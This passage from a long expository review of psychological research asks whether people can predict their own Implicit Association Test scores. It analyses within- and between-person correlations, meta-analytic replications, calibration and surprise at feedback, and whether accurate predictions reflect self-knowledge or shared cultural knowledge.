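A high within-person correlation doesn't require detailed knowledge, though. If the same woman had thought only, "I probably favour White people over the minorities, and I like children and celebrities," and marked 5, 5, 5, 2, 2, her correlation would still be .93. Most people can expect such different scores on the five tests that roughly sorting the tests into two groups is enough to produce a very high correlation.

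One person's correlation is also unreliable because it is based on only five tests. If people guessed at random, their correlations would average zero but vary with a standard deviation of about .5, so many guessers would look like good forecasters. Averaging over a large sample reduces this noise. The average for 428 random guessers would rarely be further from zero than .05.

Hahn and colleagues obtained a mean correlation of .54 between participants' predicted and actual scores across the four studies. The typical participant did better. Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, give the median for the 2014 studies as .65. The mean is lower because correlations cannot go above 1 but can fall far below the average, so a minority of participants with low or negative values pulls it down.

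Researchers can also correct for the skew with Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near its ends:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

To get a corrected mean, researchers convert each person's correlation to z, average the z values, and convert the result back. For three people with correlations of .90, .80 and −.10, the ordinary mean is .53, the median is .80, and the corrected mean is .68. All three are legitimate and appear in the literature, but comparing a mean from one study with a median from another can suggest a difference that isn't there.

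Random error in the IAT also limits how accurately people can predict their scores. Among German students who took the five tests, Goedderz and Hahn report reliabilities from .58 for celebrities to .72 for the Black–White test. If a test has a reliability of .70, even someone who knew her true reactions perfectly could expect a correlation of only about √.70, or .84, so a correlation well below 1 need not reflect poor self-knowledge. This ceiling is approximate because the reliabilities measure how consistently the tests rank different people, not how consistently they rank one person's reactions.

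### Predictions compared with explicit ratings

The thermometer ratings matched the IAT scores much less closely than the predictions did. In the 2014 studies, the average within-person correlation with the IAT scores was .20 for the ratings and .54 for the predictions. Hahn and colleagues then put both into one regression, which estimates how closely each is related to the IAT scores when the other is held constant. With the predictions held constant, the ratings were no longer related to the scores.

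With two predictors on a common scale, the weight of the ratings is

weight of ratings = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) ÷ (1 − r₃²)

where r₁ is the correlation of ratings with IAT scores, r₂ that of predictions with IAT scores, and r₃ that of ratings with predictions. The weight is zero when r₁ equals r₂ × r₃. With correlations of .20 and .54, this happens if ratings and predictions correlate about .37. The ratings would then be related to the IAT only through what they share with the predictions.

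Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, found the same when they applied the procedure to gender stereotypes:

| | Predictions alone | Ratings alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of predictions | .63 | – | .60 |
| Weight of explicit ratings | – | .52 | .07 |
| Variation in IAT scores explained | 39% | 25% | 40% |

On their own, the explicit ratings explain a quarter of the variation in IAT scores. When added to the predictions, they explain about one percentage point more than the predictions alone, and their weight of .07 is too small to distinguish from zero.

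Hahn and colleagues take this as evidence of awareness, and it weakens the argument from low correlations, which assumes that people report the attitudes they are aware of. In the same session, the same people gave thermometer ratings that hardly matched their IAT scores and predictions that matched them well. They evidently used information in their predictions that they had left out of their ratings. This fits Gawronski and Bodenhausen's APE model, in which people leave a quick reaction out of their answers if they reject it.

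But people may have left it out because of the question they were asked. On the thermometer, people rate one group at a time and see only its name, whereas on the prediction screen they compare two groups and see the photographs from the test, which is much closer to the IAT. The stereotype study suggests that this similarity matters, because its explicit questions used the same pairs of attributes as its IATs and the correlation between ratings and scores was .52 rather than .20. The topic may also have mattered, since people are probably more willing to say that they associate mathematics with men than that they feel cooler toward Black people. Either explanation would account for part of the thermometer's low correlation without people having rejected anything when they answered.

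The order of the stages is another complication, because participants gave their thermometer ratings before anyone had drawn their attention to their spontaneous reactions. Their later predictions show that they could find the relevant information when asked, but not that they had it in mind when they gave the ratings.

The regression also can't show where people got the information for their predictions. Predictions based on how people in their society usually score could account for the link between ratings and scores just as well as predictions based on introspection.

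### Replications

*Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 studies that used the original procedure and five pairs of groups. Participants predicted the pattern of their scores better than chance in all 17. In the table, b is the average slope from regressing each person's IAT scores on their predictions. The researchers first put both on a common scale for each person, so b can be read as an average within-person correlation.

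| Studies | b | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | .44 | .56 |
| Laboratory | .47 | .61 |
| Online | .27 | .37 |
| Students | .47 | .60 |
| General public | .27 | .36 |

"Corrected" most likely means adjusted for the skew of individual correlations, not for the unreliability of the IAT. In a separate experiment on baked goods, Goedderz and Hahn report a slope of .41 and an average correlation of .55 after Fisher's transformation, a rise of about the same size. If the correction is for skew, the corrected figures are better summaries of how accurately people predicted their scores on this test, not estimates of how accurate they would be with a perfect one.

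Adam Hahn, the first author of the original article, ran or closely supervised all 17 studies. One of the 17 pools the original four studies, which supply 428 of the 1,734 participants in the draft meta-analysis in Gödderz's dissertation. The results hold without them, which is evidence that the first results were not a fluke. But the remaining studies share most of their materials and much of their staff with the originals, so they can't rule out a problem with the procedure itself. Work from outside the group includes a 2022 set of studies in which Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi found accurate predictions on other topics.

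To guard against selective reporting, Goedderz and colleagues set the rules for including studies in advance and included studies that had not been published separately, which made up 13 of the 17 in the draft. These unpublished studies gave a slope of .41, compared with .51 for the published ones. Using only the published studies would therefore have somewhat overestimated people's accuracy, but it was well above zero in both groups.

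Results ranged from .26 to .63 across studies in the draft, a wider range than chance alone would produce. The clearest difference was between laboratory and online studies, but the data can't show that the setting caused it. Three of the four online studies recruited from the general public, while every laboratory study used students. The online figure may therefore be lower because of who took part, or because people look at photographs and sort words less carefully at home.

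Goedderz and colleagues think part of the difference arises because people online let their considered opinions influence their predictions. In one online study of 65 German students, the slope for predictions alone was .35, and for explicit ratings alone it was .11. With both in the regression, the slope for predictions rose to .45 and the slope for ratings fell to −.17. By the formula for two predictors, these figures imply that predictions and ratings correlated at about .6. The predictions seem to have mixed some information about the IAT scores with opinions that had little to do with them. Holding the ratings constant removed some of the influence of those opinions, so the predictions matched the scores better, an effect statisticians call suppression. Across all the studies, the same adjustment substantially reduced the gap between online and laboratory results.

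The 17 studies also support the original finding about explicit ratings. In the draft, the average slope for ratings alone was .23, and it was close to zero in the online studies. When the regressions also included predictions, predictions had a reliable positive weight in all 17 studies, but ratings had one in only two.

### Stereotypes and baked goods

People who look at photographs of two groups may notice a faint pleasant or unpleasant feeling and base their predictions on it. This could help them predict their scores on an IAT with good and bad words, but it should be much less useful for one that pairs men and women with mathematics and language. Similarly, someone who feels warmer toward women than toward men still has to work out what that implies for a test with sports and arts. Rahmani Azad and colleagues therefore reasoned that if people rely only on such feelings, they should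 predict their stereotype scores less accurately than their scores for liking.

In an experiment at the University of Cologne, participants rated how strongly they associated ten attributes with men or women, predicted their scores on five Implicit Association Tests (IATs), and then took the tests. The researchers had planned for 140 to 160 participants, but the pandemic closed the laboratory in March 2020 and left them with 86 after exclusions. Each test used one pair of attributes: mathematics and language, sports and arts, career and family, rational and emotional, or self-interest and other-interest. On average, scores followed the gender stereotype slightly or moderately for every pair.

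The slope for predictions was .63 (95% interval .56 to .71), higher than the average for social groups in the laboratory. People therefore probably don't rely only on feelings of liking to make accurate predictions. Rahmani Azad and colleagues suggest that they may also judge how easily an association comes to mind (its fluency). Someone might picture a mathematician, notice that a man comes to mind first, and base her prediction on that.

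But the slope of .63 is partly a result of how the researchers scored the tests. They scored three pairs so that a stereotypical result was positive, and two so that it was negative. Otherwise, a participant who expected to be equally stereotypical on all five tests would give the same answer five times, and a correlation cannot be calculated from answers that do not vary. With this scoring, the average D scores ranged from −.39 for emotional and rational to .39 for sports and arts. Someone who knew only the direction of each stereotype, and predicted +1 for three pairs and −1 for two, would make predictions that correlated at .98 with those averages. Almost everyone in Germany knows, for example, that people associate mathematics with men. The slope is therefore weak evidence that participants knew how strong their own associations were. To address this, Rahmani Azad and colleagues also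 compared each person's predictions with other people's.

Goedderz and Hahn chose baked goods because people's tastes in them differ and people share fewer expectations about which ones society prefers. They asked 105 people, recruited on the same campus, how much they liked bread rolls, croissants, crispbread, cake, sweet pastry and plain loaves of bread. Participants then predicted their scores on five IATs, each comparing one of the first five foods with plain bread, and took the tests. If predictions of racial bias were accurate only because people knew the usual pattern, predictions about baked goods should have been clearly worse.

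For these participants, the slope was .41 and the median within-person correlation was .59. Goedderz and Hahn found similar accuracy among 359 people who had predicted their scores for social groups in the same laboratory and language. They had not registered the study in advance, and they drew the comparison group from earlier experiments instead of assigning people to one topic or the other. Still, the result is hard to explain if people simply repeat what everyone knows about prejudice.

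Accurate predictions are easier to explain if people draw on what they know about themselves, but that knowledge need not include their spontaneous reactions. People usually know whether they like cake and have no reason to hide it. A student who has just rated croissants 7 and crispbread 2 could predict a higher score for croissants from those ratings alone. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence against the view that accurate predictions come only from shared knowledge, and much less against the view that people infer their scores from preferences they openly hold.

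### Other tasks and newly formed attitudes

An IAT score depends both on a person's associations and on how well the person resists them. Rivers and Hahn, in *What Cognitive Mechanisms Do People Reflect on When They Predict IAT Scores?*, reanalysed the data from 2014 to see whether people's predictions of racial bias reflect one or both of these. They used the Quadruple process model, which estimates four influences from the errors people make: the association that comes to mind, the ability to identify the correct key, success in overcoming the association, and guessing. A combination of activated associations and self-control explained the predictions best.

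This makes it harder to say what people know when they predict well. They may sense how strong their reaction is and also have some idea of how well they will control it, and a correct prediction doesn't separate the two. Such a model also depends on assumptions about how errors arise, so it cannot show whether people feel these processes or only make predictions that happen to match them.

If people relied on something specific to the IAT, they should be worse at predicting their scores on implicit measures that use other tasks. In a 2023 conference poster, *Further Evidence That People Are Aware of Their Implicit Attitudes*, Andreychik, Conlon and colleagues report that people accurately predicted their scores on two other popular measures. *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* reports similar results for other measures and ways of asking. The accuracy is therefore less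 likely to come from a peculiarity of the IAT or of Hahn's prediction screen. It is still unclear what people base their predictions on, since general knowledge about prejudice would help with any measure of it.

In another conference poster, *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, Andreychik and Bayha (2025) showed 204 participants an unfamiliar stimulus either 30 times or not at all. The exposures were subliminal, meaning that participants could not consciously see the stimulus. Only the group with 30 exposures accurately predicted their own implicit evaluations of it. Because the stimulus was new to them, they could not have relied on cultural attitudes toward it or on memories of how they had behaved toward it.

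The most likely explanation is that repeated exposure created a reaction that people noticed when they later considered the stimulus. If so, they were aware of the attitude but not of its cause. The result is preliminary. Finding accurate predictions in only one group does not by itself show that the groups differ, because two similar correlations can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. People who had never encountered the stimulus may also have had only weak reactions to it, and so had very little to predict.

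## Why people who can predict their scores are still surprised by them

People are sometimes surprised by their IAT results. Gödderz quotes a participant who explained their surprise at a race IAT result by saying, "I never thought of myself as having any biases against Black people." Psychologists have often treated this surprise as evidence that implicit attitudes are unconscious, but it needs another explanation if people can predict the pattern of their scores before the test.

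Not everyone is surprised by their score, and the surprise is not always strong. In a 2013 classroom study by Hillard and colleagues, students whose results showed more bias reported more surprise, but surprise ratings were generally below 2 on a scale from 1 ("very slightly or not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Schlachter and Rolf analysed online comments about IAT results and found that some people said they were surprised and others said they were not.

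Hahn's research group has two explanations for why people are still surprised by their scores. People may know how their reactions to several groups compare with each other, but not how strong those reactions are by the standards of other people or the test. They may also be able to notice their reactions but seldom do so until someone asks.

### Knowing one's pattern without knowing one's rank

People are well calibrated if they label the strength of their reactions as other people, or the test's conventions, would. They can be badly calibrated and still perfectly predict the pattern of their own scores. Suppose Dora, Erik and Fay each take three IATs and predict their scores on a seven-point scale, where 4 means no preference.

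| | D scores on the three tests | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Dora | .1, .2, .3 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Erik | .3, .4, .5 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Fay | .5, .6, .7 | 5, 6, 7 |

All three have a within-person correlation of 1, because their predictions rise in equal steps, as their scores do. On the first test, though, the scores are .1, .3 and .5, and the predictions are 5, 4 and 5. To get the between-person correlation, one multiplies each person's distance from the average score by that person's distance from the average prediction, and adds up the products:

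(−.2 × .33) + (0 × −.67) + (.2 × .33) = 0

The between-person correlation is therefore 0. It is also 0 on the other two tests, because everyone's scores and predictions rise by the same amount from one test to the next. Fay's scores are all .4 higher than Dora's, yet the two choose the same labels. Erik's scores fall between theirs, and he chooses the mildest labels.

The reverse can also happen. If Dora had predicted 3, 2, 1, Erik 5, 4, 3 and Fay 7, 6, 5, they would have ranked themselves correctly against each other on every test, and each between-person correlation would be 1. But each would have got the order of their own scores backwards, with a within-person correlation of −1.

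Real participants are between these extremes, but they predict the pattern of their own scores better than how they rank against other people. In the 2014 studies, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores was .54 within persons and .31 between persons. In the draft meta-analysis in Gödderz's dissertation, the figures were .44 and .22, and the between-person correlation was lower in all 17 studies. The IAT's unreliability explains little of this, since it would still allow much higher correlations.

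Gödderz argues that people can't learn their rank through introspection. A woman may know exactly how uneasy a photograph makes her, but to know whether she is more uneasy than most people, she needs to know how uneasy they feel. She also needs to know what counts as a "moderate" preference on the test, and few people outside psychology know how researchers label D scores. Finally, she has to be willing to apply the label to herself.

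People also tend to think they are less biased than others. In the third of the 2014 studies, participants predicted milder biases for themselves than for the average student at their university. If they were typical students, they can't have been right as a group, because their average bias would match the average student's. In 2017, Howell and Ratliff found the same belief across ten topics, including race, weight and gender.

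This belief doesn't by itself explain the low between-person correlations. If everyone underestimated their bias by one scale point, their ranking would stay the same and so would the correlation. The correlation falls only if some people underestimate their bias more than others, as Fay does compared with Dora.

### Social groups compared with baked goods

If people avoid strong labels because they don't want to look prejudiced, they should be better calibrated on a topic that isn't embarrassing. Goedderz and Hahn therefore compared how well people ranked themselves in the baked-goods experiment with how well they did in the earlier experiments on social groups. They also expected people to have a better sense of what counts as a "strong" preference for food, because people often talk about what they like to eat and see what others choose.

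Reactions to baked goods and to social groups were equally strong, with D scores averaging .42 for both when direction is ignored. But the average between-person correlation was .39 for baked goods and .21 for social groups.

| Test | Variance of predictions | Variance of D scores | Between-person correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread rolls–bread | 1.87 | .22 | .34 |
| Croissants–bread | 3.76 | .21 | .43 |
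| Crispbread–bread | 1.86 | .21 | .31 |
| Cake–bread | 3.12 | .21 | .43 |
| Sweet pastry–bread | 3.68 | .19 | .46 |
| **Average, baked goods** | **2.86** | **.21** | **.39** |
| Asian–White | 1.04 | .16 | .19 |
| Black–White | 0.98 | .18 | .19 |
| Latino–White | 0.88 | .18 | .26 |
| Celebrity–regular | 1.90 | .16 | .21 |
| Child–adult | 1.43 | .13 | .19 |
| **Average, social groups** | **1.25** | **.16** | **.21** |

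The food group was no better at predicting its scores. Its within-person slope was lower, at .41 compared with .52, although the difference was no longer reliable after Goedderz and Hahn corrected for the skew of individual correlations.

Predictions for baked goods covered all seven points of the scale, while predictions for social groups mostly went no further than "slightly more positive", even when D scores were above .75. Participants predicted some preference on 91% of the food tests but only 71% of the social-group tests. By Project Implicit's cut-off of .15, about the same share of each showed a preference, 77% for food and 78% for social groups.

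These percentages complicate the idea that people are better calibrated about food. The 71% for social groups is closer to the true figure than the 91% for food. When a test showed no preference, participants had still predicted one 94% of the time for food and 69% for social groups. When a test did show a preference, they had predicted its direction correctly 67% of the time for food and 56% for social groups. Overall, they correctly predicted whether a preference would appear, and in which direction, on 53% of food tests and 50% of social-group tests, a difference that chance could explain. The food group ranked themselves against one another more accurately, but they were hardly better at matching the test's cut-off.

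### Reluctance, ignorance of others and ignorance of oneself

Goedderz and Hahn think the correlations for social groups are low mainly because people are unwilling to call their biases more than mild. But people may also know too little about how others react or how others label their reactions, or they may misjudge how strong their own reactions are. This last possibility would most weaken claims of self-knowledge.

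Goedderz and Hahn did check a purely statistical explanation. When people differ less in their scores, there is less to predict, and the correlation falls. D scores did vary less for social groups. The standard formula for this effect is

new correlation = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the original correlation and u is the new standard deviation divided by the old one. Here u is √(.16 ÷ .21), or .87, which would lower the food correlation of .39 only to about .35. As Goedderz and Hahn conclude, the narrower range of IAT scores isn't the main cause.

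Their own explanation relies on the predictions, whose variance for social groups was less than half that for food. But milder labels don't necessarily lower a correlation. If everyone reported exactly half the bias they sensed, the predictions would vary less but the ranking would be the same. Squeezing answers into three scale points does lose some information, but sorting a normally distributed quantity into three equal groups lowers its correlations by only about a tenth. Together with the narrower range of scores, this would lower the correlation from .39 to about .3, still well above .21.

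Reluctance can explain the rest only if people differ in how much they tone down their answers, which is plausible because some people worry more than others about looking prejudiced. But ignorance can also lead people to choose mild labels. A participant who can't tell how strong her reaction is may reasonably stay close to the middle of the scale, just as a weather forecaster who knows little about tomorrow should predict something close to the average. The narrow range of predictions therefore fits either explanation.

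The five social-group tests provide better evidence because some of their topics are more sensitive than others. Few people would be ashamed to prefer a celebrity to an unknown person, or a child to an adult, and participants used a wider range of labels on those two tests than on the three about race and ethnicity. But the correlations were .21 and .19, about the same as on the test about Black and White people, whereas participants should have ranked themselves more accurately if reluctance were the main obstacle. Predictions on the celebrity test also had almost the same variance as those for bread rolls and crispbread, where the correlations were higher, at .34 and .31.

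The celebrity test is less reliable than the others, but correcting for this raises its correlation only to about .28, compared with .22 for the Black–White test and .40 for bread rolls. The samples are too small to compare any two tests with much confidence, so reluctance may still play a part. But these figures suggest that people's ignorance of others, or of the strength of their own reactions, matters more than Goedderz and Hahn's explanation implies.

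The meta-analysis gives another reason to doubt that reluctance is the whole explanation. The between-person correlations were no lower in the laboratory than online, even though a student sitting near an experimenter might be more embarrassed to predict a strong bias than someone answering at home. This is weak evidence, because people at home may also pay less attention, which could cancel out any benefit of answering more frankly.

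Even the results for food allow for considerable ignorance. A correlation of .39 means that predictions account for only about 15% of the variation in people's scores on a food test, even though people have little reason to hide which foods they like. Participants may not have known what other people mean by "a lot more positive", or may have misjudged how strong their own reactions were. They may also have based their predictions on a considered liking that differed from their quick reaction.

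An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could show one group of participants how other people's scores are distributed and which labels go with them. They could promise a second group complete anonymity, or lead them to believe that the test will expose any understatement. If the between-person correlation rose in the first group, people hadn't known enough about others' scores and the labeling conventions. If it rose in the second, they had been reluctant to be frank. If it rose in neither, they probably didn't know how strong their own reactions were. Goedderz and Hahn suggest that people could learn to calibrate their predictions but leave the question to future research.

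We would also expect high within-person and low between-person correlations if people had little personal knowledge to report. If everyone in a class predicted the same typical pattern, most of them would get their own pattern roughly right, but nobody would know how they ranked against their classmates. Calling the low between-person correlations a calibration problem assumes that people sense their own reactions.

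### Lasting and momentary unawareness

Poor calibration could explain why someone who expected a "slight" preference is startled to read "strong". It explains less well why someone would be surprised to have any bias at all. The researchers suggest attention as an explanation for that surprise.

Hahn and Goedderz (2020), in *Trait-Unconsciousness, State-Unconsciousness, Preconsciousness, and Social Miscalibration in the Context of Implicit Evaluation*, distinguish two meanings of "unconscious". An attitude is unconscious as a trait if the person can never become aware of it by introspection. It is unconscious as a state if the person is unaware of it at a particular time, even if she could become aware of it at another. They conclude that the attitudes implicit measures detect are not unconscious as a trait but are sometimes unconscious as a state.

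They also call these attitudes "preconscious", a term from Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues' work on consciousness. In Dehaene's theory, many mental processes compete for a limited workspace, and people become aware only of those that enter it. To enter, a process must produce a strong enough signal, and the person must pay attention to it. A preconscious process produces a strong enough signal, but the person isn't paying attention to it. For example, a woman absorbed in a book may not notice that her shoe pinches, but feels it at once when someone asks about her feet.

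An attitude can therefore go unnoticed either because its signal is too weak or because the person isn't attending to it, and she will say the same thing in both cases. Asking her to attend to her reactions is a way to find out which. If she then notices a reaction, it was probably preconscious. If she doesn't, the signal may be too weak, or she may be unable to become aware of the attitude at all.

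In Andreychik and Bayha's subliminal experiment, repeated exposure may have made the signal strong enough to notice. Goedderz and Hahn's comparison of social groups with food can't show the effect of signal strength or attention, because IAT scores were equally strong for both topics and all participants were told to attend to their reactions.

The attention account also gives a different reason why explicit ratings differ from IAT scores. In the APE model, they differ because people reject a quick reaction when they give their rating. Gödderz argues that this model wrongly assumes the reaction is always available to them. Someone who rates two groups as equally warm may not have noticed any reaction to reject.

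### Whether making a prediction changes what people admit

If people haven't noticed their own reactions, predicting an IAT score should teach them something. Hahn and Gawronski tested this in six studies, published in 2019 as *Facing One's Implicit Biases*. Some participants predicted their responses on IATs about minority groups. Comparison groups took the tests or received feedback on their scores without predicting them.

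Participants who had made predictions were more willing to acknowledge that they were biased, and their explicit ratings moved closer to their IAT scores. According to Gödderz's summary, taking IATs that researchers had announced as tests of racial attitudes changed neither the ratings nor acknowledgment. Feedback had no consistent effect.

Gödderz infers that making predictions taught people something about themselves. If participants had known about their biases all along and admitted them only when they thought the test would expose them, those who took the IATs without making predictions should have become franker too, because they also knew what the tests were supposed to measure.

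The inference is reasonable, but predicting a score, unlike taking a test, also commits people to an answer. Someone who has just marked "slightly more positive toward White people" has already reported a bias, so she may then acknowledge being biased simply to be consistent. Hahn and Gawronski's sixth study reduces this worry, because instructions to attend to spontaneous feelings toward members of minority groups, without any prediction, increased acknowledgment of bias as much as predicting did.

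Such instructions may also suggest that there is a bias to find, leading participants to imagine a feeling or read an ambiguous one as a sign of prejudice. But if this were all that happened, participants would tend to report more bias whatever their IAT scores, and there would be no particular reason for their ratings to match the scores more closely. The closer match is therefore better evidence than the increase in reported bias alone that participants discovered something about their attitudes.

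It also suggests that inattention partly caused the low correlation between thermometer ratings and IAT scores in the 2014 studies, where the ratings came first. If people had already noticed and rejected their reactions, attending to them again should change little.

### Noticing one's own slowness

Taking an IAT might itself make people aware of a bias. Someone who sorts quickly in one block and keeps hesitating in another can notice the difference that the D score measures. Many participants in the 2001 study by Monteith and colleagues noticed that they were not responding as they thought they should.

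This makes it more puzzling that taking the test did not increase acknowledgment in Hahn and Gawronski's studies. But participants can notice that they are slow without recognising a racial bias. The keys change sides halfway through, so they can blame the new arrangement, tiredness or a lack of practice. They may be right, since these also affect response times. Others may be too busy avoiding errors to compare their speed across blocks.

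Even a participant who infers a bias from her hesitation may have felt no dislike. She has learned of the bias by watching her own behaviour, so her case is little evidence that people can know their reactions by introspection.

### Three explanations for surprise

In 2022 Gödderz and Hahn published a pilot study and four preregistered studies that compared explanations for people's surprise at their IAT scores. Participants took a Black–White IAT, received feedback and reported how surprised they were.

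One explanation is that people know they are biased but disagree with the wording of the feedback, which would be a failure of calibration. Another is that they have not paid attention to their reactions. A third is that they only pretend to be surprised, because it would look bad to have expected the result. These explanations lead to different predictions:

| | Disagreement with the wording | Inattention | Pretence |
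|---|---|---|---|
| Are people surprised even by a slight bias? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does stronger bias in the feedback cause more surprise? | Yes | Either is possible | Yes |
| Does attending to one's reactions before the test reduce surprise? | No | Yes | Only if it leads people to admit bias or makes admitting it seem more acceptable |

In the first three studies, feedback of a strong bias surprised people no more than feedback of a mild one. This counts against both the wording explanation and pretence. In Hillard and colleagues' classroom, by contrast, surprise rose with the amount of bias.

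Predicting the result before the test reduced surprise in every study that tried it. In the third study, just encouraging people to attend to their biased reactions also reduced it. Asking them for an abstract prediction, which invited them to admit to bias without directing them to their own reactions, did not. A less threatening explanation of implicit bias did not reduce surprise either, unless people also attended to their reactions. If participants had only been pretending to be surprised, the invitation to admit to bias or the less threatening explanation should have made them more candid.

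The results therefore favour inattention as an explanation for the surprise. People who could have predicted their scores but haven't tried to are more surprised than people who have just predicted them, which resolves much of the apparent contradiction between accurate prediction and surprise. Poor calibration is still needed to explain why people rank themselves so inaccurately, but it seems to contribute less to their surprise.

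The third study also examined why predicting their scores made people less surprised by them. The reduction in surprise was correlated with whether people recognised that they were biased, not with how closely their predictions matched the feedback. The researchers did not control how much bias people recognised, so this evidence is only correlational. If recognising bias does explain the reduction, even people who predicted poorly may have been less surprised, as long as they had come to expect some bias. Reduced surprise is therefore not evidence that people knew their scores accurately.

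The failure of abstract predictions is more informative about what people relied on when they predicted their scores. Someone can reason "most people here are biased, so I probably am too" from general knowledge, without attending to her own reactions. If such reasoning were enough to remove surprise, abstract predictions should have removed it. Attending to one's own reactions evidently added something, perhaps a feeling. But looking for a reaction can also bring to mind past encounters or familiar stereotypes, from which people could infer that they are biased.

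## Whether accurate predictions show self-knowledge or shared cultural knowledge

People who grow up in the same society tend to get similar IAT results. On average they favour White people over ethnic minorities and children over adults, and someone who knows this could predict much of her own pattern of scores without knowing anything about herself. Carla did this when she inferred from where she grew up that she would be biased in favour of the young. Goedderz and Hahn call such cultural knowledge a common explanation of the 2014 results, and they and their co-workers have tested it in several ways. Even if this explanation is wrong, people may be predicting their scores from the opinions they would openly give rather than from their quick reactions.

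### How far the usual pattern goes

The woman in the earlier example predicted 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2 for tests on which she scored .40, .30, .35, −.05 and −.40, a correlation of about .94. Without the celebrity and child tests, her predictions are 5, 5 and 4 and her scores .40, .30 and .35. The averages are now 4.67 and .35, and the top line of the formula becomes

(.33 × .05) + (.33 × −.05) + (−.67 × 0) = 0

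so the correlation is 0. She was accurate only because she expected one kind of result for the three minority groups and another for celebrities and children, which almost anyone could have guessed. She may still have known more about herself than this. Her three remaining scores lie within .10 of each other, a smaller difference than random error in the IAT often produces, so there was little left for her to predict.

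The average scores of Goedderz and Hahn's 359 German participants give a rough estimate of how well general knowledge alone could predict a person's scores. On the tests comparing White people with Asian, Black and Latino people, the averages were .33, .36 and .31 in favour of White people. The celebrity test averaged −.02, which is no preference, and the child test −.41, a preference for children. These five averages have a variance of about .11, while one person's five scores have a variance of .25 on average, so the shared pattern makes up roughly 44% of the variation in a typical person's scores. Someone who predicted these averages for everyone could expect a correlation of about √.44, or .66, with each person's scores, compared with .52 for participants' own predictions.

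For baked goods, the averages vary much less. Only crispbread scored below plain bread, and the shared pattern accounts for about 17% of the variation. The same forecaster would reach about .42, and participants reached .41.

No participant knew these averages exactly, but the group's average predictions correlated .95 with the average scores for social groups and .90 with those for baked goods. Shared knowledge would produce such a match, but so would several hundred people each sensing their own reactions. A within-person correlation of .5 therefore has to be compared with the correlation that general knowledge alone could produce before it can count as evidence of self-knowledge.

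In their study of gender stereotypes, Rahmani Azad and colleagues controlled for the most obvious part of shared cultural knowledge by adding a variable to the regression that recorded only whether a stereotypical result on each test would be positive or negative. The weight of participants' predictions fell from .63 to .21 (95% interval .09 to .33), but the predictions were still related to scores. Hahn and colleagues made a similar check in 2014 with a variable that separated the three minority tests from the other two, and their participants' predictions also remained related to scores.

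Rahmani Azad and colleagues take the remaining .21 as a sign that people know how strong their own associations are. But people can share beliefs about strength as well as direction. The average scores were .39 for the sports stereotype and .28 for the mathematics stereotype, so if everyone in Cologne thinks the sports stereotype is stronger, everyone can get that part of the pattern right.

### Comparing people with strangers

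A better check is to see whether people predict their own scores more accurately than someone else's predictions do. Hahn and colleagues introduced this comparison, and the later studies carry it out as follows:

1. Pair each participant's IAT scores with the predictions of another participant, drawn at random from the same sample.
2. Calculate how well the strangers' predictions match the scores, in the same way as for people's own predictions.
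3. Draw new pairs and repeat, 1,000 times in all.
4. Put each person's own predictions and the stranger's into one regression, again for 1,000 sets of pairs.

The strangers were predicting their own scores and knew nothing about the people they were paired with. If their predictions also match those people's scores to some degree, that accuracy must come from what people in the sample have in common. If participants used only shared knowledge, their predictions of their own scores should be no more accurate than the strangers' predictions.

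| | Own, alone | Stranger's, alone | Own, together | Stranger's, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | .63 | .56 | .46 | .25 |
| Social groups | .52 | .415 | .428 | .223 |
| Baked goods | .41 | .202 | .391 | .058 |

On gender stereotypes, strangers' accuracy was .56, nearly nine-tenths of what participants achieved when predicting their own scores. Rahmani Azad and colleagues had not expected this, and they suggest it happened because their sample was unusually uniform, since 85 of the 86 participants were students. On baked goods, strangers were only half as accurate as the participants themselves.

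People's own predictions were still more accurate than the strangers' in all 1,000 pairings on each of the three topics. For stereotypes, the best set of strangers' predictions reached .62, compared with .63 for people's own. Chance is a poor explanation even for this narrow gap. If people had no personal information, their own predictions would be like one more random set of strangers' predictions, and would beat all 1,000 others only about once in 1,000 studies. However, the advantage for stereotypes is small.

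The weights from the joint regression are easier to misread. A weight of .428 for people's own predictions of social-group scores might look like the amount of personal knowledge left after removing shared knowledge. But one stranger's predictions are an error-prone record of what everyone knows, and holding them constant removes only part of it. If people's own predictions were worth no more than a stranger's, the regression would divide the weight equally between the two:

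equal weight = r ÷ (1 + m)

Here r is the correlation between a stranger's predictions and the scores, and m is the correlation between two people's predictions. The published weights imply that m is about .45 for social groups, so each set of predictions would get a weight of .415 ÷ 1.45, or about .29, if people had no self-knowledge. The corresponding weights are about .34 for gender stereotypes and .15 for baked goods. The actual weights for people's own predictions are higher by .12 for stereotypes, .14 for social groups and .24 for baked goods. People's own predictions therefore contain personal information on every topic, but much less than one might infer from .46 or .428.

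The between-person correlations also suggest that people weren't relying only on shared cultural knowledge, since the correlations would be zero if everyone gave the same culturally expected answer. They averaged .24 for gender stereotypes (95% interval .14 to .33), about the same as for social groups. They ranged from .17 for arts and mathematics to .34 for self-interest, but with 86 people those differences could easily be due to chance.

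Goedderz and colleagues likewise conclude from their 17 studies that people have insight beyond the normal pattern. The kind of insight is less clear, because a person's predictions can fit her scores better than a random stranger's without her looking inward. The stranger may differ from her in sex, age or ethnicity. If a woman correctly believes that women associate mathematics with men less strongly than men do, she can adjust the usual pattern for her own sex, and her prediction will be more accurate than a male stranger's. People also disagree about what their culture prefers. Someone from a village where everybody distrusted city people may have picked up that distrust and assume it is normal, so even her idea of "what most people think" may fit her scores better than a stranger's idea does.

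A stricter comparison would use strangers who share the participant's background and beliefs about the culture. Averaging the predictions of many such strangers would also reduce the effect of individual errors.

Rahmani Azad and colleagues think even the shared part counts as awareness. They asked participants to predict their own results, not those of their culture or other people. Participants applied the stereotypes to themselves, sometimes against their stated beliefs, and were right. These participants did have a correct belief about themselves, but so does Carla, and a stranger could have reached hers from the same evidence. If a correct belief is enough for awareness, people could be "aware" of a bias they had no way of detecting in themselves.

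### What the predictions reflect

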